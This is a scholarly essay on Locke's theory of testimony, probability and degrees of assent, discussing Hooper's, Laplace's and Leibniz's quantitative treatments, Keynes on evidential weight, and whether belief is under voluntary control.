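In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (IV.xvi.10), Locke argues that testimony has less force the further it is from "the original truth", by which he means the existence of the thing itself. He draws this rule from English law, under which an attested copy of a record is good proof, but a copy of a copy is not admitted in court, however credible the people who attest it. Locke thinks this practice is wise. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, but a second man who repeats his report gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the second's report gives weaker proof still.

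Locke says he dwells on this because some people suppose that opinions gain force as they age. A claim that no sensible person would have found probable when it was first made is treated as certain a thousand years later, only because many people have repeated it. He insists that "no probability can rise higher than its first original" (IV.xvi.11). If a hundred authors cite one chronicler, there is still only one witness, and his testimony may be weaker, since people misquote through passion, carelessness or misunderstanding. Locke does not want to belittle history. He values ancient records above almost anything and wishes there were more of them.

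Locke's rule applies to authors who merely copy. If one of the hundred had compared the chronicle with coins or inscriptions from the period, she would be a new witness to that evidence, and the probability could rise above what the chronicler alone supports. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to find out which later writers had independent access to evidence.

### Putting numbers on witnesses

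The chemist Robert Boyle, Locke's friend, had already argued that two merely probable testimonies to the same thing can amount to what he calls a moral certainty, even if the second witness is no more credible than the first. In a passage that MacIntosh quotes, Boyle observes that English courts will not usually convict a man of murder on the word of one witness but will on the word of two.

In 1699 the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society printed *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous paper that scholars now usually credit to George Hooper, later Bishop of Bath and Wells. The clergyman Edmund Gibson, who sent the paper to the journal's editor, Hans Sloane, had a religious purpose. In the letter he sent with it, *Letter 0601* of the Sloane correspondence, he worried that a recent article in the journal had helped "Deists and Atheists".

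Hooper measures credibility by money. Someone tells me that I have been given £1,200, and I trust him enough that I would pay no more than a sixth of the sum to insure against his being wrong. His report is then worth £1,000 to me, or five sixths of certainty. If he had it from another man whom I trust equally, the news is worth five sixths of £1,000, or about £833, and at third hand about £694. So successive reporters multiply. Three reporters in a chain, each 0.9 reliable, give

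0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Independent witnesses to the same event work the other way. One witness who is 0.9 reliable leaves 0.1 of certainty wanting. A second supplies nine tenths of what is missing and leaves 0.01, and a third leaves 0.001. Three independent witnesses therefore give

1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999.

Hooper's chain of reporters agrees with Locke's hearsay rule, and his independent witnesses agree with Locke's view that the number of witnesses matters. Hooper's figures show that the decay can be slow. He compares it to the loss of present value, at compound interest, of money payable in the future. If each reporter preserves 100/106 of the certainty he receives, half is gone after twelve reporters. Written copies are safer than memories. If one copy lasts a hundred years and preserves 100/101 of the certainty, a single line of copies takes about seventy copyings, or seven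 thousand years, to lose half.

Hooper's rule for independent witnesses counts cases in which one witness is right and the other wrong, even when they agree. The mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert pointed out that two witnesses who agree on a yes-or-no question are either both right or both wrong. The Genevan scholars Prevost and Lhuilier followed him in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797). If each of two witnesses tells the truth five times in six, there are 25 ways out of 36 for both to be right and 1 way for both to be wrong. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 25/26, not Hooper's 35/36. For three witnesses at 0.9, the corrected figure is 0.9986 and Hooper's is 0.999, so the error is tiny.

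Hooper says that ten witnesses, each worth half of certainty, together give 1023/1024 of certainty. If "half" means that each witness is wrong as often as right, their agreement is no evidence for the claim and leaves its probability unchanged.

Hooper may have meant something else by "half", and Lambert's own theory shows what. He sorts a witness's reports into true ones, false ones and insignificant ones, where the speaker talks carelessly about something he does not know, so that his word proves nothing either way. Call their numbers v, m and i. For two equally credible witnesses who agree, the probability that they are right is

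(v² + 2vi) / (v² + 2vi + i² + m² + 2mi).

With five true reports, one false and none insignificant, this gives 25/26. With five true, none false and one insignificant, it gives 35/36, which is Hooper's figure. Hooper's rule is therefore correct for witnesses whose reports may be insignificant but are never false. The missing sixth of certainty is not evidence that such a witness's report is false. *The combination of evidence* (Shafer, 1986) treats Hooper's rule as the simplest example of a modern method that combines evidence through "belief functions" instead of ordinary probabilities. A belief function can leave part of a person's confidence uncommitted, which Locke also seems to allow when he lets someone with little evidence waver without leaning far either way.

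Prevost and Lhuilier noticed that when a report passes through a chain of people and the only possible answers are yes and no, a second liar who reverses the first liar's report restores the truth. If three reporters are each truthful with probability 0.9, the final report is therefore true with probability 0.756, not 0.729. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the general case in *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820). He obtained 0.756 for two possible answers and 0.729 when the possible answers are endless, because a second error then has no real chance of restoring the truth.

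Hooper also leaves out the listener's own experience, which is half of what Locke told people to weigh. He considers only the credibility of the witnesses, so their word counts the same whether they report rain or an elephant on a frozen river. Laplace brings the listener's experience back. He imagines an urn with one white ball and many black ones, and a witness who says that the white ball was drawn. The more black balls there are, the more likely it is that the witness lied or made a mistake.

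Suppose, with invented figures, that the king of Siam's experience makes it 1 in 10,000 probable that water freezes, and that the ambassador speaks the truth 99 times in 100. In 10,000 such cases, the ambassador would report ice truly about once and falsely about a hundred times. After hearing him, the king should therefore think it about 1 per cent probable that water freezes. A second independent and equally reliable ambassador would raise the probability to about 50 per cent, and a third to about 99 per cent. On Hooper's rule, a single ambassador would have made it 99 per cent.

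A report of something improbable can still be credible. If a witness says that ticket 437 came out of an urn of a thousand tickets, Laplace finds that the report is as credible as the witness, although the chance of that ticket was only one in a thousand. A liar would have had 999 false tickets to choose from and no particular reason to name 437. For the same reason, two witnesses who separately name the same ticket are almost certainly right. Laplace adds that their agreement proves much less if they could have talked to each other beforehand. Locke's list includes the number of witnesses but not their independence.

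Tradition can even gain strength when several independent chains of reporters agree. Prevost and Lhuilier consider two separate chains of two reporters each and assume, unlike in their yes-or-no calculation, that a falsehood anywhere ruins a chain. If each reporter is 0.9 reliable, each chain is worth 0.81, but the agreement of the two is worth about 0.95, more than the word of one eyewitness. The gain disappears when the reporters' reliability falls below about 0.83. They point out that the gain comes from the growing number of witnesses, not from the passing on, so Locke's claim that each remove weakens a proof still holds. They are much harder on John Craig, a Scottish mathematician who supposed in 1699 that belief in a story decays with time and distance according to a fixed law, and who calculated that written testimony to the life of Jesus would lose its force in the year 3150. They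 reply that time weakens a report only by fading a witness's memory or adding another reporter to the chain.

### Analogy

Testimony has to come from someone who was in a position to observe. Locke gives the examples of angels, the inhabitants of other planets, and the particles that make up a flame, none of which anyone has seen. In such cases, he says in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (IV.xvi.12), analogy is "the only help we have". A claim about something hidden is more probable the more it agrees with what a person has already established about things he can observe.

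Rubbing two bodies together violently makes them hot and often sets them on fire. A burning candle gives off heat without any visible rubbing, but it is reasonable to suppose that the same kind of cause is at work on a smaller scale. Locke concludes that heat and fire probably consist in a violent agitation of the "imperceptible minute parts" of the burning matter. He was largely right, since physicists now explain the heat of a body by the motion of its particles. Locke reasons in the same way that colours probably come from the arrangement of tiny parts, because rearranging the visible threads of velvet or watered silk changes its appearance.

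Locke's next analogy has aged less well. He argues that creatures below human beings differ from one another by small steps, so there are probably many ranks of intelligent beings above us, rising by equally small steps towards God. This reasons from the differences between animals to beings of a quite different kind. Locke says that "wary" analogy guides experiments, and the heat analogy did suggest some, such as rubbing other materials, but it is hard to think of an experiment that could test for ranks of angels. Beyond this advice to be wary, he gives no test for telling a good analogy from a poor one.

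Analogy might have helped the king of Siam. He had presumably seen melted wax and fat harden as they cooled, and could have wondered whether water would do the same if it got cold enough. If this had raised the probability he gave to ice from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the ambassador's word alone should have raised it to about 92 per cent.

### Must evidence be certain?

Wolterstorff calls Locke's duty to gather evidence the "principle of evidence". On his reading, the evidence must consist of things one knows, in Locke's strict sense. The article *Testimony and John Locke's Principle of Evidence* denies that Locke requires this.

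The wording of IV.xv.4 supports Wolterstorff. Locke speaks of conformity with a person's "knowledge, observation, and experience" and does not mention conformity with the person's beliefs. The requirement also prevents a person from building an elaborate set of opinions that rests on nothing, which would be possible if beliefs could support other beliefs without limit. Locke seems to assume that each line of support has a solid starting point when he gives his rule that a probability cannot rise above its origin.

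But Locke's treatment of witnesses is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Someone who believes a report must assume that the witness is honest and competent, and nobody knows that about another person in Locke's sense of knowledge. Even a man who accepts the triangle theorem on a mathematician's word may be relying only on the mathematician's "supposed veracity". A reader who believes that Caesar defeated Pompey strictly knows only that there are marks on the page before him. It is only probable that a historian wrote those words and that copyists preserved them. The passage on analogy raises the same difficulty. Locke tells people there to compare hidden things with "truths that are established in our minds", and one of these is the general truth that rubbing produces heat, which he thinks nobody knows for certain.

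Wolterstorff could reply that these beliefs are only intermediate steps. I believe the historian is honest for other reasons, and if I trace those back far enough, I will reach something I know. This is possible, and it would make sense of both sets of passages. But most people could not trace their reasons back that far, because their reasons for trusting historians come largely from teachers and other books, whose reliability they accept on further testimony.

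The rule of matching belief to probability also does not require every piece of evidence to be certain. Suppose a woman is 0.9 sure that a letter is genuine, and that a genuine letter would make its story 0.9 probable. She can multiply the two to give the story a probability of 0.81, plus a little for the chance that it is true even though the letter is forged. She would go wrong only if she treated the letter as certainly genuine. If Locke allows this, then Plantinga's complaint that nothing certain supports the rule does not apply to him, because Locke never required evidence to rest on certainty.

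## The degrees of assent and how they might be measured

Locke names the degrees to which a person is inclined to believe a proposition after weighing the grounds for it. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (IV.xvi.6–9), he describes these degrees in order, starting with the firmest, and the evidence that produces each one.

| Evidence | Locke's example | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| The fact fits a person's own constant experience and everyone else's, and fair witnesses report it (IV.xvi.6) | Fire warmed a man; iron sank in water | Assurance |
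| Things usually happen this way, and many trustworthy witnesses report this instance (IV.xvi.7) | The emperor Tiberius put his own advantage before the public's | Confidence |
| Experience favours neither side, and unsuspected witnesses agree (IV.xvi.8) | Julius Caesar lived in Rome and defeated Pompey | Assent that a person cannot avoid, which Locke does not name |
| Witnesses contradict common experience or one another (IV.xvi.9) | None | Belief, conjecture, guess, doubt, wavering, distrust, disbelief "&c.", in no stated order |

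Locke numbers only three degrees of assent: assurance, confidence and unavoidable assent. He applies this scale only to matters of fact that somebody could have witnessed. He says people hold opinions about angels or the particles of a flame "with variety of assent", but he does not name the varieties.

### How the scale is built

In all three numbered degrees the witnesses are good and agree, but the degrees differ in how well the reported fact fits experience. If all the English people who mention last winter say that it froze, their report fits every winter an Englishman remembers, and Locke thinks the listener can be nearly as sure of the frost as he is of the sum 7 + 4 = 11. He extends this assurance to predictions that the same thing will happen again. The claim about Tiberius fits experience less perfectly, because most men, but not all, prefer their own advantage to the public's.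 Experience gives no reason to expect or doubt that a man called Caesar beat a man called Pompey, just as it gives no reason to expect a bird to fly left rather than right.

The scale therefore leaves out many ordinary cases. If a notorious liar says that it froze in England last winter, the testimony is worthless, but the frost is still very probable.

Locke's descriptions also do not quite match his own order. He calls the claim about Tiberius "extremely probable", but assent that a man cannot avoid, as in Caesar's case, sounds at least as firm. Some invented figures suggest why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose historians are 1,000 times more likely to agree on a story if it is true than if it is false. Their agreement raises the story's probability to 0.999 if experience made it 0.5 beforehand, and to 0.99975 if experience made it 0.8. Favourable experience adds almost nothing to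 testimony this good, but it adds much more to poor testimony. A witness who is only twice as likely to tell the story if it is true would raise the same starting probabilities to 0.67 and 0.89.

### Doubt and distrust

Locke's shorter list in IV.xv.2 runs from "full assurance and confidence, quite down to conjecture, doubt, and distrust". If this list matches his scale of probability point for point, doubt is near the bottom, and a person who doubts a proposition thinks it improbable.

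In the longer list in IV.xvi.9, however, doubt is the fourth of seven words, between belief and disbelief, and wavering comes next. Someone who wavers leans neither way, or first one way and then the other. It would be odd if wavering lay further towards disbelief than doubt, so it seems best to take the two words as names for much the same middle state. Modern usage is a poor guide because "I doubt it will rain" now means that it probably won't, but in Locke's time it could mean that the speaker suspected it would.

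Gambier, a later writer quoted by H. H. Price in *Degrees of Assent*, understood the words in a similar way. He says a very slight preponderance of evidence gives ground for suspicion or conjecture, then lists words for stronger evidence, up to moral certainty. He sets apart "doubt, wavering, distrust, disbelief", the same four words as Locke, in the same order. So Gambier puts the turning point of the scale around doubt.

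Distrust is harder to place on a scale. When Locke lists it among the "degrees of assent" in IV.xv.2, he seems to mean very weak assent to a proposition. But in IV.xv.5 he says that a mind may reject a proposition, as well as receive it, more or less firmly, so distrust could instead be mild assent to the proposition's denial.

Distrust and disbelief are better understood as weaker and stronger assent to a proposition's denial, and doubt as assent to neither side. If distrust were just weak assent to the proposition itself, a man with no evidence about whether the number of stars is even would distrust both "the number is even" and "the number is odd", since his assent to each is as weak as it could be. In fact, he has no opinion about either. A person who distrusts a report must have something against it, such as the witness's motive to lie.

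Price mentions an everyday way to gauge these states, which is to ask how surprised a person would be to turn out wrong. Someone who is fairly sure that John will visit this afternoon would be very surprised if he did not, and someone surer still would offer to eat his hat. At the lower end, a person who hears blackbirds sounding the alarm around a hawthorn bush might say that he would not be altogether surprised if there were an owl in it. The test also separates doubt from distrust, since the man with no opinion about the stars would not be surprised by either answer, while the man who distrusts a report would be a little surprised to find it true.

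The test fails for lotteries, though. Before a draw from an urn of a thousand tickets, a sensible person is 99.9 per cent sure that ticket 437 will not be drawn. If it is, he feels no surprise, because he expected some ticket to be drawn and has no special interest in that one. People also feel surprise in only a few rough grades.

### Assurance and seeing for oneself

Locke says that "we make little or no difference" between certain knowledge and the beliefs that reach assurance. The theologian John Henry Newman, who denied that assent has degrees, thought this inconsistent with Locke's rule, by which a person's assent should fall short of certainty whenever the evidence does. Price grants the point and offers only a partial defence. He thinks people may act as resolutely as if they had a demonstration, but have no right to assent as firmly. Locke is slightly more careful in IV.xvi.6 than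 in the passage Newman attacks. He says the Englishman has "almost" as little doubt of the frost as of the sum, which leaves room for a small difference.

Scholars also dispute whether a person who sees something in front of him has knowledge or only assurance. Locke calls this state sensitive knowledge, meaning knowledge through the senses that something outside the mind exists. Rickless (2015) argues in *Degrees of Certainty and Sensitive Knowledge* that it is not really knowledge by Locke's own definition. Rockwood (2013) sets out the case for this view in *Is Sensitive Knowledge 'Knowledge'?* before rejecting it. The main passage supporting this view is IV.xi.3, where Locke says that what the senses tell us is "not altogether so certain" as intuition or demonstration, yet is "an assurance that deserves the name of Knowledge".

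Locke told Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, that to know and to be certain are the same thing. Rickless infers that anything less than certain is not knowledge. Rockwood replies that certainty has degrees for Locke, who calls intuition the "most certain" kind of knowledge and speaks of intuition and demonstration as "degrees of certainty". Sensitive knowledge could then be less certain than either and still be certain.

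Rickless also relies on the word "assurance", which Locke uses for the highest kind of probable belief. But Rockwood points out that Locke says "full assurance" accompanies intuitive knowledge too. Nagel, in *Sensitive knowledge*, adds that Locke sometimes uses the word for a mere feeling of confidence, as when he says a man may have great assurance that a message came from God without any ground for it (IV.xix.10).

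Finally, Locke says that sensitive knowledge "passes under the name of Knowledge", which may suggest that it is not really knowledge. Rockwood answers that Locke also uses "passes for" to describe something that really is what it is called. Locke says that in England, thrusting the point of a sword into someone "passes for" a distinct kind of action, called stabbing.

Locke's example of the man walking on ice is perhaps the plainest evidence against Rickless. When someone sees the man, Locke writes, "it is past probability; it is knowledge". Locke's account of assurance in IV.xvi.6 also fits seeing badly, because assurance depends on a long run of similar experience and on other people's agreement. A traveller who sees an unfamiliar animal has neither, yet Locke thinks he knows that something is there. If the king of Siam had seen men walking on a frozen river, he would not have had to weigh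 the sight against his lifelong experience of water as a liquid, as he had to weigh the ambassador's word.

Rickless's view avoids a difficulty. Locke defines knowledge as perceiving that ideas agree, and it is not obvious which ideas agree when a person looks at the sun. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke*, Keith Allen, Jennifer Nagel and Lex Newman answer that the mind marks each idea with the faculty that produced it. When a person sees the sun at noon, the idea of the sun comes with the idea of sensation, and when they remember it at night, it comes with the idea of memory. Having a sensation means being affected by something outside the mind, so the idea of the sun is linked to the idea of sensation, which is linked in turn to the idea of real existence. Allen and Nagel think that both links amount to knowledge. Newman thinks it only probable that a given idea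 came through the senses, so on his view sensitive knowledge includes a probable belief.

When people hallucinate, their idea of the sun may carry the wrong mark. This supports Lex Newman's view and, taken further, Rickless's. Nagel replies that treating sensitive knowledge as very probable belief would not satisfy a sceptic either, since ancient sceptics such as Sextus Empiricus also attacked claims of probability. Her reply weakens the motivation for Rickless's view but does not explain the hallucination. Locke seems to mean that seeing gives knowledge, though this is hard to reconcile with the certainty he requires of knowledge.

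### Earlier English scales

English writers had graded certainty before Locke. William Chillingworth, an Oxford theologian, argued in *The Religion of Protestants* (1638) that God does not require people to believe more firmly than their reasons deserve. His Catholic opponent held that faith must rest on infallible certainty, but Chillingworth thought that moral certainty, the kind people have about well-attested facts, was enough. His rule for belief was very like the one Locke published half a century later, though he used it mainly to defend a view about faith.

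John Wilkins, a bishop and a founder of the Royal Society, gave a fuller scale in *Of the Principles and Duties of Natural Religion* (1675). He divides certainty into physical certainty, which comes from the senses, mathematical certainty, from demonstration, and moral certainty, from evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt. Below these he puts opinion or probability, where some reasonable doubt remains. Wilkins says that when the evidence is equal on both sides, the mind hesitates and does not properly assent, which agrees with the view that doubt is a midpoint.

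Wilkins and Locke draw the line between knowledge and belief in different places. Wilkins counts moral certainty as a kind of knowledge, so a person can know that a distant city exists because everyone says so. For Locke, the person can believe this with any firmness short of certainty, but cannot claim to know it. Locke's division is neater, since it depends only on whether a person perceives the connection between ideas. But it counts both the conviction that Rome exists and a guess about tomorrow's weather as beliefs that differ only in degree.

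The philosopher Ian Hacking dates this kind of continuous scale between knowledge and opinion to the decade around 1660. Before then, on his account, philosophers treated the two as different in kind. In *The History of Emergences*, Daston (2007) says that Hacking traces the change to a new idea, that one thing can be evidence for another without anyone's testimony. She adds that Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found the same idea centuries earlier, in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and that Hacking came to acknowledge the force of their case. Chillingworth's book, published more than twenty years before 1660, also suggests that people were already matching assent to evidence.

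### Leibniz's reply

Locke rejects precise rules because witnesses and circumstances vary so much. This is a good reason to think that nobody can write a rule for judging how far to trust a particular witness, but a weaker reason to think that there can be no rules for combining such judgments. Hooper's method of multiplying the credibility of successive reporters is a precise rule, although the listener must first estimate each reporter's credibility.

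Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought there should be a whole logic of such rules. He replied to Locke in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. According to Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays*, Leibniz finished the book at about the time Locke died, in 1704. He left it unpublished partly because he had hoped to draw a reply from Locke. It appeared in 1765.

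Theophilus wants "a new kind of logic" to treat the degrees of probability. In the translation reproduced in *Gottlieb Wilhelm Leibniz*, an online guide to Leibniz's writings on the subject, he complains that Aristotle never supplied "a necessary balance for weighing probabilities". He thinks this logic should start with games of chance, since mathematicians such as Pascal and Huygens have already begun to apply calculation to them.

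Suppose one player wins if two dice show 7 and another wins if they show 9. Three combinations make 7 (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4) and two make 9 (3 and 6, 4 and 5), so the players' probabilities of winning are as 3 to 2. The principle is that equally possible cases deserve equal consideration. Theophilus says German peasants have long applied it when they sell land. They ask three groups of appraisers to value it, and if the estimates are 1,000, 1,400 and 1,500 crowns, they add them and divide by three to get 1,300.

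Locke thinks a person who has only probability has no demonstration, but Leibniz thinks probabilities themselves can be demonstrated. *Leibniz's new kind of Logic* (Cussens, 2026) quotes an earlier work in which he writes that people who lack the data to prove a conclusion can still "give demonstrations at least concerning the probability itself". For example, we can demonstrate that two dice are one and a half times as likely to total 7 as 9, even though we can't demonstrate which total will come up.

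The principle works only if a person can tell which cases are equally possible, and Leibniz got this wrong. In a letter of 1714, which Cussens also quotes, he says it is as easy to throw 12 with two dice as to throw 11, because each has only one combination. But a red die and a blue die can make 11 in two ways, with the 6 on either die, and 12 in only one, so 11 is twice as likely. His ratio of 3 to 2 for 7 and 9 is right only because every combination he counted there can occur in two ways.

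Even a great mathematician could miscount the cases with dice, so it is hard to see how anyone could count them for a historian's honesty. Leibniz still had some hope of extending the method beyond games. He says that jurists distinguish many degrees of conjecture and that legal procedure is a kind of logic. He also points out that courts admit opinion, which Locke excludes from the grounds of probability. Judges may ask witnesses what they think and why, as well as what they saw, and they defer to experts. But Cussens reports that when Jacob Bernoulli, who was writing a book on the mathematics of probability, asked Leibniz in 1703 for legal examples to calculate with, Leibniz had none to give.

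Leibniz seems to be right that degrees of probability can obey exact rules, and Locke seems to be right that those rules do not determine what numbers a person should put into them. But Locke's rule could be exact in Leibniz's sense only if "preponderancy" had a single definite meaning.

### What "preponderancy" measures

By "preponderancy", Locke could mean either the share of evidence that favours a claim or the margin by which favourable evidence exceeds opposing evidence. If all pieces of evidence are equally strong, eight for and two against gives the same share as eighty for and twenty against, 0.8, but the margins are 6 and 60. The two measures can also rank cases in opposite orders. Three for and none against gives a share of 1 and a margin of 3, while 60 for and 20 against gives a lower share, 0.75, but a larger margin, 40.

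The image of a pair of scales does not settle the matter, because the beam's tilt depends on how the scales are built. If the pans hang from points level with the central pivot, the tilt depends on the difference between the two weights. If they hang from points below the pivot, the same difference tilts the beam less when both pans are heavily loaded.

Which measure is right depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose the evidence is testimony, and ten independent witnesses answer yes or no to a single question that was an even bet beforehand. Each gives the right answer six times in ten. One "yes" multiplies the odds in favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and one "no" divides them by the same amount, so a "yes" and a "no" cancel out. With eight against two, the odds are

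1.5⁸ / 1.5² = 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 to 1,

which is a probability of about 0.92. With eighty against twenty they are 1.5⁶⁰ to 1, or about 37 billion to 1. Only the margin matters here.

Now suppose the evidence is past experience, and eight of the last ten ships on a dangerous route came home. A merchant should give the next ship a probability of about 0.8 of returning. If he has records of a hundred ships, eighty of which came home, the probability should still be about 0.8, because the share that returned is the same. It would be absurd for him to become almost certain that the next ship is safe just because he has read about more voyages, when a fifth of them ended in shipwreck.

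Locke says that probability rises and falls with "common observation in like cases" and "particular testimonies in that particular instance" (IV.xvi.9). The merchant's records are observation of like cases, and the ten witnesses give testimony about a particular instance. Locke therefore uses a single word for two kinds of evidence that we ought to add up differently. In addition, the margin works for witnesses only if they are independent and their reliability is known. If 1,006 witnesses say yes and 1,000 say no, the margin is again six, but the near-even split would suggest that they were all guessing.

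In his chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume measures the force of the stronger side by its margin over the weaker, telling people with opposing experiences to "deduct the smaller number from the greater." He says a hundred instances against fifty give only a doubtful expectation, but a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance.

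Hume's rule of subtraction gives 50 for a hundred instances against fifty and 99 for a hundred against one, which is the right order. But it also gives 50 for fifty against none, and fifty instances without an exception hardly make for a doubtful expectation. The shares of favourable instances are 0.67 for a hundred against fifty, 0.99 for a hundred against one, and 1 for fifty against none. These shares match Hume's verdicts better than his own rule does, as one would expect if he is thinking of repeated experience, like the merchant's.

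### Balance and weight

The merchant with a hundred records still seems better off than the one with ten, though both should assign the same probability to the next ship's return. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it increases the weight either way.

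In Keynes's urn example, someone who knows that the urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers should give a probability of one half to drawing white. Someone who knows only that each ball is black or white should also say one half, since he has no more reason to expect one colour than the other. The balance of evidence is even for both, but the first person's evidence has more weight.

Locke's list does not include this distinction. Both people would have to say that they doubt or waver, though one knows the urn thoroughly and the other knows almost nothing about it. If they drew balls, putting each one back, and got ten white in a row, the person who knows the proportions should still say one half and attribute the run to luck, while the other should strongly expect the next ball to be white.

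Weight also affects how easily a person should change his mind. If eight cases favor an opinion and two oppose it, six more contrary cases would balance the evidence, but if eighty favor it and twenty oppose it, sixty more would be needed. The margin between favorable and contrary cases is a fair measure of how much new contrary evidence it would take to balance the old, though it is the wrong measure of how likely the next ship is to return. Locke's worry about undiscovered evidence should therefore trouble a person more the less evidence he has seen.

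The word "firmness" is similarly ambiguous. To assent firmly may mean to think a proposition very likely, or to be slow to change one's mind about it. Locke mostly means the former when he states his rule, since he matches assent to probability. But the "stiffness" he complains of in people who have not examined their opinions (IV.xvi.3) is at least partly a refusal to reconsider. The small merchant may be as confident as the large one that the next ship will come home, but he should be more willing to revise his estimate.

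Keynes was unsure how important weight is. It matters most when a person can choose between acting now and looking for more evidence. Leibniz makes a similar point about Locke's advice to rely on past judgments. In the modernised version of the *New Essays* published by Early Modern Texts, Theophilus agrees that courts cannot reopen every case, but notes that they sometimes allow an appeal on new evidence. He thinks people should likewise remain open to revising important decisions where delay does no harm.

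## Whether people can control how firmly they believe

Locke tells people how firmly they ought to believe things, and he blames those who believe too firmly. But it seems that people ought to do something only if they can, and they may be unable to change their beliefs at will. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe by noon that there is an elephant in the next room, you could want the money and still be unable to believe it.

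Locke holds that people cannot choose how firmly they believe. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he writes that "assent is no more in our power than knowledge" (IV.xx.16), and he considers knowledge as involuntary as sight. If he is right, it is unclear what people would have to do to follow a rule about how firmly to believe.

### What Locke leaves to the will

Locke thinks people cannot believe the side of a question that seems less probable to them. He says this is as impossible as believing "the same thing probable and improbable at the same time" (IV.xx.15). On this view, a juror who finds the evidence of guilt stronger can vote to acquit but cannot make himself think the prisoner innocent.

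The juror does control his inquiry. He can sleep through the defence witnesses, ask to see the knife again, or stop thinking about the case as soon as he reaches a verdict he likes. Locke makes the same point with his comparison to sight, in which a man chooses where to turn his eyes but not what he then sees.

People can also sometimes suspend their assent, and Locke describes two ways they do it (IV.xx.13–14). Because arguments are made in words, a listener can suspect that a long one hides a fallacy. He can also say that he does not yet know everything that might be said on the other side. Locke observes that this second excuse is so broad that it is hard to tell when a person can no longer use it.

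But a person's control over assent has limits. Locke says that someone "can scarce refuse his assent" when he has inquired carefully, the proofs make a proposition highly probable, and he has no good reason to suspect a fallacy or hidden counter-evidence. For example, nobody who considers whether printing letters jumbled at random would often form a coherent discourse would hesitate to say no. Where there are good reasons for suspicion, Locke says that assent, suspense and dissent are "often voluntary actions".

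If a man can "dissent" at will from the side with the stronger visible proofs, he seems to be taking the less probable side, which Locke rules out later in the same section. Perhaps his suspicion counts as evidence. For example, a buyer who sees flawless accounts from a seller with a record of fraud may conclude that the accounts are false. He can choose how long to think about the seller's record, but his conclusion then follows from the evidence he has considered.

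When Locke discusses whether people can control their beliefs, he writes mostly about which side a person takes, but his rule concerns how firmly they take it. Someone who cannot choose a side might still have some choice about how confident to be. Locke rules this out for the clearest cases, where he says that nobody would "waver", but he does not discuss intermediate cases. His comparison with sight suggests that he would rule it out there too, because someone looking at a grey wall cannot decide to see it a shade lighter.

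### Why the stakes matter

Locke needs people to be able to stop inquiring because he wants to hold them responsible for some of their errors. If they could not, he says, "ignorance, error, or infidelity, could not in any case be a fault" (IV.xx.16).

Locke does not think it is always a fault to stop inquiring. There are millions of truths that a person has no need to know, such as whether Richard III was crooked or whether the medieval friar Roger Bacon was a mathematician or a magician. Nobody's interests depend on the answers, so it is not surprising if people accept the common opinion or the first one they meet. Locke calls what is at stake in a question its "concernment." When a person thinks that good or evil depends on taking the right side and seriously examines the evidence, the greater probability settles his assent.

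A man does little wrong if he gets his opinion of Richard III's back from a play, but he would do wrong to choose his child's medicine that way, because the higher stakes oblige him to inquire further.

Locke says that in unclear cases a man may content himself with the proofs he has, if they favour the opinion he would like to hold, and "stop from further search". A calculation, which is not Locke's, shows how far this trick can take him. Suppose a merchant wants to believe that his ship is sound, when in fact it is not. He starts with an even chance, and then collects independent reports, each of which is right six times in ten. Each report therefore tells him that the ship is sound with probability 0.4. If he can go on collecting reports for as long as he likes, the probability that the favourable ones will at some point lead by one is

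0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

So he has a good chance of finding a moment when the evidence is on his side. But a lead of one entitles him to a confidence of only 0.6. To reach a confidence of about 0.92, he needs a lead of six, and the probability of ever getting that is

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09.

A person who weighs evidence properly can easily stop gathering it when it leaves him mildly hopeful, but he can seldom make himself nearly sure of something false this way. To do that, he usually has to do something worse, such as hearing only the witnesses he expects to agree with him and treating them as a fair sample, or misjudging how much weight the reports deserve.

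### The causes of error

If assent follows probability, people's wide disagreement needs explaining. In IV.xx, Locke attributes error to four causes: people lack proofs, lack the skill to use them, lack the will to look at them, or measure probability wrongly.

Locke says most people lack proofs because they are poor. A man who spends his life in hard labour, he says, can know no more of the world than a packhorse driven up and down one narrow lane to market can know of the country's geography. He considers such people's ignorance of learned proofs unavoidable. Some rich people are no better off, because their country's laws keep them from inquiry. They swallow opinions as foolish people swallow a quack's pills, but without the freedom to choose their doctor.

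Locke does not excuse either group completely. If ordinary people had no guide but luck, he says, a countryman might be eternally happy for being born in Italy, and a labourer damned for being born in England. He thinks God must have given everyone faculties good enough to find the way, and that nobody is too busy to think about his soul (IV.xx.3). In *Of the Conduct of the Understanding*, published posthumously in 1706, he adds that Sundays give Christians enough time (§8). He cites the Protestant peasants of France, who were poorer than English labourers but, he says, understood their religion better than many richer people in England.

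People who lack skill have the proofs but cannot weigh them. Locke says some can follow only one syllogism and others only two, and they cannot always tell which side has the stronger evidence (IV.xx.5). In the *Essay* he declines to say whether the cause is the body, the soul or lack of practice, but in the *Conduct* he mostly blames lack of practice. He excuses the few who have a natural defect, and compares the rest to a countryman who has never added up three figures and must now find the balance of a merchant's long account (§6). The countryman can't do it today, but with practice he might be able to in a year.

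Locke is harshest about people who have the time, money and ability to investigate but don't. He compares them to people who won't open a letter that they expect to contain bad news, or who avoid adding up their accounts because they fear they are in debt (IV.xx.6). He scolds gentlemen who would be ashamed to wear a patched coat but are content to fill their minds with borrowed scraps of common opinion. This is the chapter's clearest case of blame, because these people can choose to examine the evidence even though they can't choose what they would conclude from it.

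### Four wrong measures of probability

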